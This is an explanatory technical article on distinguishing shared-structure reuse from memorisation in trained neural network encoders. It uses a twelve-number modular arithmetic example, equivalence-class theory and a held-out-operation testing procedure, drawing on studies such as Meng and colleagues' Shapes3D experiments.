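# Telling reuse of shared structure from memorisation in learned representations

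## Shared representations and memorised answers

A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure runs the network on examples with known answers and gradually changes the weights until the right answers become probable. A network that scores well after training may have memorised its examples one by one, or it may have learned a regularity that also holds for inputs outside the training set. If it was trained on several tasks, it may use one internal description of the input for all of them or a separate one for each. This difference matters to anyone who wants to use the network for a new task, but it can't be determined from the score on the old tasks.

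An operation is a rule that assigns an answer to an input or a tuple of inputs, such as adding two numbers modulo 97 (keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 97) or judging whether two pictures show the same shape. The encoder is the part of the network that turns an input into a vector, a list of numbers that is the input's representation. During training, a smaller part on top of the encoder, the head, turns this vector into an answer. A readout also turns vectors into answers, but it is a small new model that a researcher fits later, for one operation, while keeping the encoder's weights fixed.

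The networks in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) take two numbers between 0 and 96 and learn three operations at once: x + y, x·y and x² + y², all modulo 97. The three operations share one encoder, a transformer, which is the type of network behind today's language models. In the smallest version, the encoder turns each pair into 128 numbers. A separate head for each operation then outputs one of 97 possible answers. Half of the 9,409 possible pairs went into training and the other half into the test.

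### Three ways to be right about twelve numbers

A much smaller case is enough for the theory. The inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 11, each written as four binary digits, so 6 is 0110 and 11 is 1011. The network trains on two operations, the remainder modulo 2 and the remainder modulo 3.

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
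| Remainder modulo 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remainder modulo 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The network could memorise these 24 answers by storing them in a table, each tied to one number and one operation. The entry for 7 would then have no bearing on the entry for 8.

It could also learn a separate rule for each operation. The remainder modulo 2 is the last binary digit. For the remainder modulo 3, it could alternately add and subtract the binary digits, starting by adding the rightmost, and take the remainder of the total. This works because the place values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on alternately leave remainders of 1 and 2 when divided by 3, and 2 is equivalent to −1 modulo 3. For 11, which is 1011 in binary, the sum is 1 − 1 + 0 − 1 = −1, which is 2 modulo 3. Both rules hold for every number, and neither uses anything the other computes.

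The remaining possibility is that both operations use one representation. The encoder could compute a number's place in a repeating cycle of six, where 0 to 5 take places 0 to 5, 6 returns to place 0, 7 to place 1, and so on. The place determines both answers. Any number at place 4, such as 4 or 10, is even and leaves remainder 1 modulo 3. No coarser grouping of the inputs would determine both answers, so the six places are the required state for the two operations.

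### The networks that fitted random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that the stored table could no longer be dismissed as a theoretical worry on the grounds that a network was unlikely to become useful by memorising answers. Zhang and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2017, and later papers usually cite it under that year.

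The researchers took CIFAR10, a collection of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so that the labels had nothing to do with the pictures. They then trained standard image networks on it with the usual settings. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on test pictures, where guessing gets 10%. With the true labels and otherwise the same settings, it reached 100% in training and 85.75% on the test. On ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels and scored 0.11% on the test, about the same as guessing.

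So a network can get a perfect training score by memorisation alone. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any set of answers on n inputs of d numbers each. The twelve numbers above have four digits each, so 28 weights are enough for each operation.

The result shows only what such networks are able to store. It does not show that a network scoring 85.75% on new pictures relied on storage, and that network plainly did not rely on it entirely. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) sets out the puzzle that these networks generalise well on natural data although the range of functions available to them is not simple, even in an effective sense.

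A network can memorise its training labels and still represent useful distinctions between inputs. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2025) reports on a network trained on handwritten digits, roughly 72% of which were mislabelled. The network classified 34% of the test digits correctly, but a readout fitted to one of its later layers, using the same corrupted labels, classified over 80% correctly. Some of that success may owe little to training, since *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) found that the same kind of readout also beats chance on networks with random, untrained weights. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training on random labels sometimes helps later training on fresh images and sometimes hurts it. The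 three solutions for the twelve numbers are best treated as pure types, which real networks may mix.

### What held-out examples can settle

The standard way to detect a stored table is to keep some examples out of training. If the numbers 4, 9 and 11 are left out, a network that stored a table has no entries for them and can only guess, with a 1 in 216 chance of getting all six answers right. A network that learned either separate rules or the six-place cycle gets all six right.

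Grokking is generalisation that appears long after a network has fitted its training examples. Accuracy on held-out examples stays near chance for much of that time, then climbs. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described it in *Grokking*, using small transformers that learned operations such as division modulo 97 from half of all the equations. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but held-out accuracy took nearly a million steps to reach that level. Later definitions quantify the delay. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, count a run as grokking when held-out accuracy first exceeds 95% at least 500 passes through the data after training accuracy has reached 100%.

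For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, Power and colleagues saw no generalisation within their training budget, even with 95% of the equations in the training set. They remark that the data is effectively random to such a network. A longer run might have led to generalisation, since division needed ten times the usual budget to show the full delay before generalisation. Accuracy on held-out examples shows whether and when a network generalises, so nobody should report a training score without it.

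No number of further examples from the two operations can distinguish the two general solutions, because separate rules and a shared representation give the same answer for all twelve numbers under both operations. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) make the general point in *Beyond Task Success*. If U is the encoder and q the head, accuracy is a property of the combination q(U(x)), so a low error does not show what could be recovered from U(x) without q.

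Training should find structure that serves several tasks sooner than structure that serves one, because the shared structure gets more frequent and more consistent weight updates. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* reviews the theory behind this. But this tendency doesn't guarantee sharing, and Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, found a case where it fails badly. They trained networks to add two pairs of numbers modulo 100, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. One adder would have been enough for both. After training, they froze the weights and searched for the subset that each sum needed.

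Csordás and colleagues found that networks that added two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, had learned addition separately for each pair. The networks were 100% accurate on both. When the researchers kept only the weights for a + b, the network still got a + b right every time but got c + d right only about 1% of the time, which is no better than guessing. When they removed the weights for a + b, accuracy on c + d was 94% in a plain feedforward network and 100% in a recurrent one, a type that processes its input over several steps.

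The set-up made duplication easy. To use a single adder, the network would have had to route both pairs of numbers to the same place, and Csordás and colleagues suspect that routing is the hard part to learn. When they trained networks to add and to multiply through the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared more weights near the input and output and fewer in between. Sharing seemed to depend more on where the numbers enter and leave than on how similar the operations are. The accuracy figures did not reveal whether the networks shared weights or duplicated them.

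### Why whole operations have to be held out

If the trained operations cannot separate the two general solutions, a different operation is needed. One example is deciding whether a number is at most one step from a multiple of six. The answer is yes for 0, 1, 5, 6, 7 and 11, and no for the rest. The readout is as simple as possible. It computes a weighted sum of the representation's components and outputs yes if the sum is above zero. Its only labelled examples are the numbers 0 to 5.

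Suppose the shared encoder has one component for each of the six places, switched on when the number is at that place. A readout with positive weights for places 5, 0 and 1 and negative weights for the others fits the six examples. The same weights also give the right answers for 6 to 11, which were not among the readout's examples.

Now suppose the encoder holds two separate rules and puts their results side by side, with two components for even and odd and three for the remainders modulo 3. 0 and 3 have the same remainder modulo 3, but the answer is yes for 0 and no for 3, so "even" needs a larger weight than "odd". 1 and 4 also share a remainder, but the answer is yes for 1 and no for 4, so "odd" needs a larger weight than "even". No set of weights can meet both requirements, so the readout cannot fit even its six examples.

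A stored table with one component per number fails differently. The readout fits 0 to 5, but fitting them provides no information about the weights for 6 to 11.

The result in this example depends on the readout, the question and the number of labels. The separate rules contain everything needed to work out the answer, and a readout that could combine components ("even and remainder 0") would find it. A plain weighted sum would have been enough for an easier question, such as whether the number is a multiple of six. With all twelve numbers labelled, the stored table would also have passed. This is why reuse here means performing a new operation using distinctions the encoder already makes, with little new data and a simple readout. If either condition is missing, the readout can do the learning itself.

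Freezing the encoder matters for a similar reason. Sager and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 31 with two variants of the same training method. Networks from both variants learned the same algorithm, with test accuracies of 99.8% and 97.6%, but one variant used the equivalent of about 254 of 256 neurons and the other about 154. When training continued on subtraction, the networks with the smaller circuit adapted about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been nearly idle. Retraining speed therefore depends on both what a network can reuse and how much spare capacity it has.

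Differences remain when the encoders are frozen. Meng and colleagues trained fifteen encoders, five from each of three training recipes, on pictures of simple 3D shapes, and all fifteen scored exactly 100% on the validation examples of the original task. On new rules, with few labelled examples, the average score was 0.641 for one recipe and about 0.604 for the other two. The gap was small but had the same sign in all five matched comparisons, and the original scores could not have predicted it because they were identical.

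### Counting answers in bits

Accuracy doesn't measure how confident the network was in its answers, but code length does depend on this. Code length is the number of bits needed to transmit the correct answers to someone who has the same network and inputs but not the answers. A correct answer to which the network gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits.

If the network gives the correct answer probability 1/2, encoding that answer takes 1 bit, the same as reporting the result of a fair coin flip. If it gives the correct answer probability 0.97, encoding takes about 0.04 bits. If it is confident in a wrong answer and gives the correct one probability 0.03, encoding the correct answer takes about 5 bits.

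For the twelve numbers, a network that guesses uniformly has a loss of 1 bit on each remainder modulo 2 and log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, on each remainder modulo 3. The total for all 24 answers is about 31 bits. A network that has a general rule for the remainder modulo 2 and gives every correct answer probability 0.97 has a total loss of about half a bit on those twelve remainders, compared with 12 bits for guessing.

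A finished stored table also gives its own entries a probability near 1, so encoding those answers with it takes almost no bits. To count the bits fairly, we must either include those needed to describe the table or encode each answer before the network trains on it. The online code does the latter by predicting each block of answers with a model trained only on the earlier blocks.

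## Which distinctions a set of operations requires

For the numbers 0 to 11, the remainder modulo 6 is enough to work out the remainders modulo 2 and modulo 3, and no coarser grouping of the numbers is. Meng and colleagues generalise this observation in their October 2026 preprint. Given a set of operations, their theory determines which inputs an encoder can treat alike while still allowing every operation to be computed.

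### Grouping inputs by their answers

Let H be a finite set of operations, each of which gives every input exactly one answer. Two inputs x and x′ are equivalent if h(x) = h(x′) for every h in H. This equivalence divides the inputs into classes, and that division is the required state. For example, suppose the inputs are the integers from 0 to 11 and H consists of taking remainders modulo 2 and modulo 3. Then 0 and 6 are equivalent because both are even and both are multiples of 3, but 0 and 3 are not because only 0 is even. The classes are {0, 6}, {1, 7}, {2, 8}, {3, 9}, {4, 10} and {5, 11}.

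The required state is less obvious for the networks that learn x + y, x·y and x² + y² modulo 97. Swapping x and y changes none of the three answers, so (3, 8) and (8, 3) are equivalent. No other pairs are equivalent, because the sum and the product determine a quadratic equation whose solutions are x and y, and a quadratic has at most two solutions modulo a prime. The 9,409 pairs therefore form 4,753 classes, of which 97 contain a single pair (x = y) and 4,656 contain two.

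A representation is sufficient for H if, for every operation in H, some readout, however complicated, gets the right answer from it for every input. The required state is sufficient because all members of a class have the same answer for each operation, so a readout can look that answer up in a table with one row per class.

Earlier work contains much of this. For a single task, *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) calls a representation sufficient if it has as much information about the answer as the input has, and proves that a sufficient representation ignores irrelevant variation exactly when it is also minimal. In *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021), Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues extended the question to many tasks. They let the user declare some inputs equivalent, such as a photograph and a cropped copy, and calculated how many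 bits an encoder must keep to serve every task that respects the equivalence. This number is the entropy of the class label, which for six equally likely classes is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Identifying one of the twelve numbers takes exactly one more bit, to distinguish 0 from 6 or 1 from 7. Meng and colleagues derive their classes from a list of operations instead of a list of harmless changes to the input.

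### What an encoder can merge

Suppose an encoder U is sufficient for H and gives two inputs the same vector, U(x) = U(x′). Every readout then receives the same vector for both and must return the same answer. Since the readouts are right, h(x) = h(x′) for every h in H, so x and x′ are in the same class. A sufficient encoder therefore merges inputs only within a class, which means that its representation refines the required state. It may represent 0 and 6 by different vectors, but it can't merge 0 with 3. *Certified Task-Conditioned Active Observability* (2026) contains the same argument for an observer who learns by running experiments, where two cases are equivalent if they have the same label and the same distribution of results in every future experiment.

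Adding operations to H can split equivalence classes but never merge them, so the required state never becomes coarser. Two inputs that are equivalent under the larger set must agree on all the old operations as well as the new ones, so they were already equivalent. An added operation can also leave the classes unchanged. For example, x² + y² equals (x + y)² − 2xy, so the networks trained modulo 97 would have the same required state without x² + y².

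If two inputs are in different classes, at least one operation in H has different answers for them. If an encoder gives both inputs the same vector, any readout for that operation returns the same answer for both and is wrong on at least one. More labels or a larger readout won't fix this, because the readout receives identical vectors.

### How much error a lost distinction causes

A merged pair matters little if one of its members hardly ever comes up. Meng and colleagues therefore also give the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate that any readout can reach. Among the inputs that share a vector, the best a readout can do is to return the most common answer, and it is then wrong on all the others. The Bayes error is the average of this loss over all vectors, weighted by how often each occurs:

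B = E[1 − max over y of P(h(X) = y | U(X))].

Suppose an encoder outputs only a number's place in the cycle of six, and the new operation is the remainder modulo 4. If all twelve numbers are equally likely, each place stands for two numbers with different remainders, so B is 1/2. If the data contain only the numbers 0 to 6, only 0 and 6 share a place, and B falls to 1/7. If the data contain only 0 to 5, B is zero, although the encoder is the same.

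B is positive exactly when the vectors with mixed answers have a positive total probability. Two colliding points in a continuous range of inputs add nothing to B if each has probability zero. Further layers can't reduce B if they receive only the merged output. Testing can miss a lost distinction if the test set leaves out one side of it.

### Which new operations fit the classes

| Class | {0, 6} | {1, 7} | {2, 8} | {3, 9} | {4, 10} | {5, 11} |
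|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder modulo 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remainder modulo 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Remainder modulo 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Remainder modulo 4 | 0 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 0 | 3 and 1 | 0 and 2 | 1 and 3 |

The remainder modulo 6 factors through the classes, meaning that the class determines the answer. So does the earlier question of whether a number is at most one step from a multiple of six. The remainder modulo 4 doesn't factor through them, because 0 and 6 share a class but have the answers 0 and 2. If the network had also trained on this operation, the required state would have had twelve classes, because the remainders modulo 3 and 4 together identify every number from 0 to 11.

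Failure on the remainder modulo 4 doesn't show that an encoder fails to share structure. The six-place encoder is a clear case of sharing, and it can't determine that remainder. Subtraction modulo 97 is a similarly misleading test for networks trained on x + y, x·y and x² + y². Those three operations give the same result when x and y are swapped, so the networks don't need to distinguish (3, 8) from (8, 3), but subtraction gives 92 for the first pair and 5 for the second.

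Choosing the new operations at random makes this worse. Suppose a coin flip assigns yes or no to each of the twelve numbers. The labelling respects the classes only if both members of each pair get the same label. This has probability 1/2 for each of the six pairs, so 64 of the 4,096 possible labellings respect the classes, and two of those give every number the same answer. A randomly chosen operation therefore mostly tests whether the encoder can still tell 0 from 6, 1 from 7 and so on. Such a test would favour memorisation, because an encoder that stores a separate entry for each number can make these distinctions and the six-place encoder can't. For the pairs modulo 97, the chance that a random labelling respects the classes is 2⁻⁴⁶⁵⁶.

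The older theory of multitask learning avoids the problem by assuming that old and new operations come from one source. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; journal version 2000), this source is an environment, a probability distribution over related tasks. The learner sees examples of n tasks and looks for features that suit all of them. The number of examples it needs per task grows in proportion to a + b/n, where a is the number needed if the right features are already known and b measures the size of the set of possible features. With a hundred tasks, finding the features adds about a hundredth as many examples per task as it would with one task. Features that do well on enough tasks will probably also do well on new tasks from the same environment.

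Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, sharpened these bounds and worked out when sharing helps. For a new task, the part of the error bound due to learning the representation typically shrinks with the square root of the number of training tasks, and the part due to fitting the new predictor shrinks with the square root of the number of its examples. If the data have d dimensions and all tasks depend on the same K of them, then with very many tasks the error bound for shared learning is √(K/d) times the bound for learning each task alone. That is a tenth for K = 10 and d = 1,000. If K is close to d, sharing isn't worth the extra computation. These theorems concern how much data is enough to learn good shared features. They don't show whether a particular trained network has them, and they don't cover operations from outside the environment.

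### The encoder that copies its input

An encoder that copies its input, U(x) = x, merges no inputs, so it is sufficient for the trained operations, for the remainder modulo 4 and for all 4,096 yes/no labellings, even though it has learned nothing. Sufficiency alone is therefore not evidence of reuse, which is the main limit of the theory so far.

Standard information theory has the same limitation. No processing of an input can increase its mutual information with the answers, so a copy of the input always gets the highest score. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power can learn as much from the encrypted text as from the plain text, but an ordinary reader learns next to nothing from it. The paper's measure counts only the information that a chosen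 family of predictors can use, which is the number of bits per answer that the best predictor in the family saves by seeing the representation. By this measure, decryption creates usable information, and an encoder can too.

Whether two encoders count as different also depends on the readout. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove that if two representations hold the same information about a detailed task, they also hold the same information about any coarser task that follows from it. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020) used a similar step, proving a property for one detailed task to obtain it for a whole family of tasks. The most detailed task is reconstructing the input, so if each encoder's output is enough to reconstruct the input, no operation can separate the two encoders unless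 the test restricts the readout or the data.

Restricting the readout to a weighted sum is enough to detect one kind of copy. If the encoder passes on the four binary digits of each number, no choice of weights can answer the earlier question of whether the number is at most one step from a multiple of six. The answer is yes for 0 and 6 (0000 and 0110) and no for 2 and 4 (0010 and 0100). Both pairs have the same digit totals in every position, so the scores of 0 and 6 have the same sum as the scores of 2 and 4, whatever the weights are. A correct readout would need the first sum to be above zero and the second to be zero or less.

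A copy with one component per number escapes this restriction, just as the stored table did with all twelve numbers labelled, so it can be detected only by limiting the labels. In *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) worked out what an encoder needs to serve every operation that respects a given set of classes. If the readout and the labels are unlimited, the class only has to be recoverable. If the readout is a weighted sum, it must be able to pick out the class, and the number of dimensions the vectors span must be at least the number of classes minus one, which is five for six classes. The encoder that puts separate rules for the remainders modulo 2 and 3 side by side has five components but spans only four dimensions, so a weighted sum of those components must fail for at least one operation on the six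 classes.

With few labels, the encoder must also give all members of a class the same vector, so that a label for 0 also gives the answer for 6. With k equally likely classes and n randomly drawn labels, the worst-case expected error is (1 − 1/k)ⁿ, the chance that the class of a test input hasn't appeared among the labels. After six labels, this error is 0.33 for the six-place encoder. It is 0.59 for the copy with one component per number, where every number is its own class, but the gap closes with enough labels.

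### A bound for restricted readouts

Meng and colleagues relate the required state to the error of a restricted readout. Their bound applies to any state at least as fine as the required one. It assumes that the representation's coding is fixed, so it does not cover encoders that code a distinction differently from input to input. The answer to an operation on m inputs may depend only on their states, as in "Same shape?", where m = 2.

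Pick some way of guessing each input's state from its vector, and let ε be the average rate at which the guess is wrong. Combining the guessed states gives a guessed answer to the operation. Let η be the lowest error with which any permitted readout can reproduce these guessed answers, and α the lowest error with which any permitted readout can reproduce the true ones. Then

η − mε ≤ α ≤ η + mε.

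The proof compares a permitted readout's error on the true answers with its error on the guessed ones. These errors can differ only where the answers differ, which requires at least one of the m states to be wrong. The probability of that is at most mε, so the two errors differ by at most mε. Because this holds for every permitted readout, the lowest errors also differ by at most mε. If each of the two states in "same shape?" is wrong 2% of the time and the best readout misses 5% of the guessed answers, the lowest error on the true answers is between 1% and 9%.

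This is the error of the best readout, which a researcher with few labels may not find. For a finite collection of D possible readouts fitted on n independent examples, the upper bound grows by √(2 ln(2D/δ)/n), with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 readouts and δ = 0.05, the extra term is about 0.15 for 1,000 examples. For 16 examples it is above 1, so the bound is uninformative in the low-shot setting where reuse matters most. Meng and colleagues present the bound as a way to separate the causes of error, not to predict their own low-shot results.

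An encoder from which the state is easier to recover can be worse for reuse. Meng and colleagues show this with two random bits, where the operation is whether the bits differ. One encoder outputs both bits, so the full state can be recovered without error. The other outputs only whether they differ, so any guess at the full state is wrong half the time. With a weighted sum as the readout, the first encoder has an error of at least 1/4, because a straight line can get at most three of the four combinations right, while the second has an error of zero.

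Better recovery lowers ε but can leave η high, since η depends on the form in which the encoder presents the state. This happens with the twelve numbers. Separate rules for the remainders modulo 2 and 3 let a flexible readout recover all six places perfectly, so ε is zero and α equals η. But the best weighted sum still misclassifies two of the twelve numbers, for instance 3 and 9, when the task is to tell whether a number is at most one step from a multiple of six. An encoder that kept only the answer to this question would get all twelve right, but its output wouldn't be enough to compute either of the trained operations without error.

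## How to run a test on held-out operations

Choosing new operations that respect the required state prevents failures unrelated to sharing. A researcher still has to check that the readout didn't learn the new operation on its own, that the operation wasn't already easy to compute from the raw input, and that the encoder's training didn't include any information about it.

### What to hold out

Holding out examples of the trained operations exposes a stored table but can't distinguish separate rules from a shared representation. Another option is to hold out pairings of inputs with trained operations. For example, a network might be trained on the number 9 only in questions about its remainder modulo 2, then tested on its remainder modulo 3. A network with separate rules can pass this test too, because the binary digits of 9 are enough to work out the answer. The test is more informative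 when the inputs are arbitrary names. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, gave 5,075 real cities ID numbers and trained a transformer on seven geometric tasks, such as finding the distance between two cities. The transformer never saw any coordinates. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean, continued training with questions about them from a single task, and tested the transformer on the other tasks using those cities.

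A few distances to known cities are enough to locate a new one, so a network that updated one shared map could have done all the other tasks. But training on distances carried over to none of them, while training on angles carried over to all the other tasks. The weights could change during this extra training, so the result depends on how the network learns as well as on what its tasks already share.

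Holding out whole operations is the strictest test, and it is needed because a network can memorise both operations and individual examples. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes transformers that behave like a memorising predictor after training on few tasks and like a generalising one after training on many. A network that has memorised its training tasks can still do well on new examples from those tasks, so such examples are a poor check for this kind of memorisation.

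### The procedure

1. List the trained operations and the new ones before looking at any encoder's results on the new ones. Fix the type of readout, the numbers of labels and the measure of success at the same time.
2. Work out the required state of the trained operations. Sort the new operations into compatible ones, whose answers the required state determines, and incompatible ones, whose answers it doesn't. Keep both groups. For the twelve numbers, the remainder modulo 6 is compatible and the remainder modulo 4 isn't.
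3. Train several encoders with each training method, starting from different random seeds. Compare only encoders with nearly the same accuracy on the trained operations. If they all score 100%, compare their losses too, since equally accurate networks can differ in confidence.
4. Discard the old head, along with any extra heads that helped in training.
5. Freeze the encoder.
6. Fit a new readout for each new operation at several data budgets, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 labels per class and then all the labels. Give every encoder the same labelled examples.
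7. Plot accuracy against the number of labels and compare the whole curves. Average over operations and choices of labels within each seed before comparing training methods, because a thousand operations tested on one encoder are still evidence about one encoder.

A single budget isn't enough, as in the example of the twelve numbers. The table gives the worst-case expected error, (1 − 1/k)ⁿ, at four budgets, with k = 6 for the six-place encoder and k = 12 for the encoder with one entry per number.

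| Labels | Error, six places | Error, one entry per number | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 24 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With 48 labels, the two encoders look almost equal, because nearly every number has appeared among the labels and the readout for the stored table has been trained on almost all the answers. With one label, neither encoder does well. The difference is largest in between, at a point that depends on the number of classes, which a researcher usually doesn't know for a real encoder. An online code can summarise the whole curve as a number of bits.

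### Uninformative operations and leaks

A compatible operation can still be a poor test of sharing. For example, "Is the number odd?" only renames the answers of a trained operation. Of the 64 yes/no operations that respect the six classes, most are too easy for the encoder that puts separate rules side by side. Each operation has one list of the remainders modulo 3 that get a yes among the even numbers, and another for the odd numbers. A weighted sum can answer the operation if and only if one list contains the other. This holds for 46 of the 64 operations, including the two that give every number the same answer. Only the other 18 separate this encoder from the six-place one when all the labels are available. One of the 18 is whether a number is at most one step from a multiple of six, since its lists are {0} and {1, 2}.

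A new operation can leak into training in several ways, most directly when a trained operation already determines its answer. A network trained on the remainder modulo 6 has in effect also been trained on the remainder modulo 3, so the remainder modulo 3 can't count as held out. Extra labels used to shape the encoder also leak the new operation if it is a function of them.

Information from the final test also leaks when a researcher uses its scores to pick the layer, the readout or the readout's settings. Meng and colleagues kept the readout's type and settings fixed within each experiment instead of tuning them for each encoder. For operations on pairs, the researcher should split the pictures before forming the pairs, so that the same picture can't appear in both a labelled pair and a test pair.

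### Baselines

The simplest baseline is the same readout fitted to the raw input. If it does as well as the readout fitted to the encoder's output, performance on that operation is not evidence of what the encoder learned. For example, a weighted sum of a number's binary digits is enough to tell whether the number is odd or even.

An untrained encoder with the same architecture and random weights is harder to beat, because it can turn an input into many varied components, some of which a readout can use. In *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026) compared seven pretrained models with randomly initialised copies on time series classification. They froze every encoder and fitted four types of readout. Over 183 comparisons, the pretrained encoders averaged 68.9% and the random ones 66.4%, and the pretrained encoder lost 53 times.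 After correction for multiple comparisons, only one of the seven models had a statistically significant advantage over its random copy.

Training makes a larger difference on other data. In *EEGDash Corpus* (2026), which concerns recordings of the brain's electrical activity, a trained encoder had a mean score of 0.331 over seven tasks, while an untrained one had 0.200.

Comparing the frozen encoder with a new network trained from scratch on the new operation shows how much labelled data the encoder saves. With many labels, the new network may overtake the frozen encoder because all of its weights can adapt. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives full learning curves for pretrained game-playing and control agents on held-out environments, and one type of agent adapts faster than another in most of them. Such a comparison ranks the agents,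 but measuring how much the earlier training contributed also requires a curve for an agent trained from scratch.

Shuffled-state training is a control for methods that use extra labels to teach the encoder a state. The researcher assigns those labels to the wrong inputs, so the encoder still has an extra task, but one unrelated to the inputs. If the benefit remains, the states didn't cause it. Another useful check is to fit the readout on the true states. If the readout still fails, either it or the data budget is inadequate for the operation, and the failure can't be attributed to the encoder.

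| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Compatible operations take few labels with the encoder and many with every baseline | The encoder already makes the distinctions in a usable form, which is evidence of reuse |
| The raw input or the untrained encoder gives the same curve | The operations were too easy to show an effect of training |
| Compatible operations take many labels but then succeed | The encoder keeps the distinctions in an inconvenient form or has a separate entry for each input |
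| A simple readout fails with all the labels and a flexible one succeeds | The distinctions are present but need combining, as with separate rules |
| Every readout tried fails with all the labels | The encoder has probably merged inputs that have different answers |
| Incompatible operations are as easy as compatible ones | The encoder keeps details beyond the required state, as a copy of the input or a stored table does |

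The last row shows why the test keeps the incompatible operations. With the six-place encoder, a readout learns compatible operations quickly, but its error on the remainder modulo 4 never falls below 1/2. With a copy of the input that has one component per number, it learns both at the same rate. Real encoders probably keep some surplus detail, so the contrast will usually be less sharp.

### Equal on the trained task, unequal on new rules

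Meng and colleagues followed most of this procedure with their fifteen equally accurate encoders, which they trained on a picture collection called Shapes3D. Five had source-only training, meaning that they learned just the original task, which was about relations between pairs of inputs. Another five had state-preserving training. This adds a second head that has to name a state chosen by the researchers, and the total loss is

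L = L_source + λ · L_state,

where L_state is the average of −log p for the correct state and λ sets its weight. The last five had the same training with the names of the states swapped consistently, which should make no difference.

The test began with 2,032 candidate evaluations of new rules. A check that used no learned encoder classed 1,008 as solvable, 1,008 as unsolvable and 16 as having only one answer. A further screen left 1,004. On these, source-only training had the highest average score over budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 labels, at 0.641. State-preserving training averaged 0.604, or 0.603 with swapped names. With all the labels, state-preserving training scored only 0.003 lower than source-only training.

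So the extra training made reuse worse here, but it improved reuse for rules built from the three states it had taught: "match", "mismatch" and "unknown". Each new rule checked two inputs for one condition: at least one match, at least one mismatch, at least one unknown, or the same state in both. The three states form six possible combinations if order doesn't matter. In each round, the researchers kept one combination out of both the encoder's training and the readout's examples, then tested on it. This meant testing new rules on new combinations, which is harder than testing new rules alone.

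Six combinations and four rules give 24 cases. The researchers dropped three because a readout given the true states failed on them. In all three, the rule was "same state" and the missing combination was two equal states, such as two matches. The component that signals two matches is then never on in the readout's examples, so the readout can't learn what it means.

| New operations | State-preserving minus source-only, low-shot | The same with all labels |
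|---|---|---|
| 1,004 evaluations of other rules | −0.037 | −0.003 |
| 21 cases built from the taught states | +0.172 (95% interval 0.099 to 0.259) | +0.024 (−0.026 to 0.099) |

The low-shot gain in the 21 cases had the same sign for all five seeds. It exceeded the gain with all the labels by 0.147 (interval 0.104 to 0.191). Ample data probably hid the difference for the same reason as with the twelve numbers. A readout needs fewer labels when the encoder makes the states easy to read, but with enough labels it can also find them in a representation where they are harder to read.

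The near-tie with all the labels also suggests that state-preserving training kept the distinctions needed for the 1,004 other evaluations but made them harder to use. If it had merged inputs that those rules distinguish, no number of labels would have closed the gap. This added difficulty would explain why the order reverses. The second loss rewards an encoder for making three particular states prominent, which helps with questions about those states but may make other features less prominent. Meng and colleagues say only that the reversal is consistent with their theory, which allows the order to change between families of operations but doesn't predict which encoder will do better on a given family.

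### State recovery and the failed controls

To check that the second loss worked as intended, the researchers fitted a readout to identify the state directly. They scored it by macro-F1, which is the average over the three states of a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect macro-F1 is 1. It rose from 0.555 after source-only training to 0.965 after state-preserving training. In the same comparison, low-shot accuracy on new operations rose from 0.649 to 0.836, a gain of 0.187 with an interval from 0.101 to 0.288. Accuracy varied much more between seeds for the source-only encoders, with a standard deviation of 0.113, than for the state-preserving ones, with 0.027.

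Two controls used useless extra labels, one with random states and the other with the true states shuffled among the inputs. State-preserving training beat them by 0.585 and 0.658, which puts their accuracies at about 0.25 and 0.18. Both are far below the 0.649 for source-only training, and below the 0.5 that guessing would get on a task with two equally likely answers.

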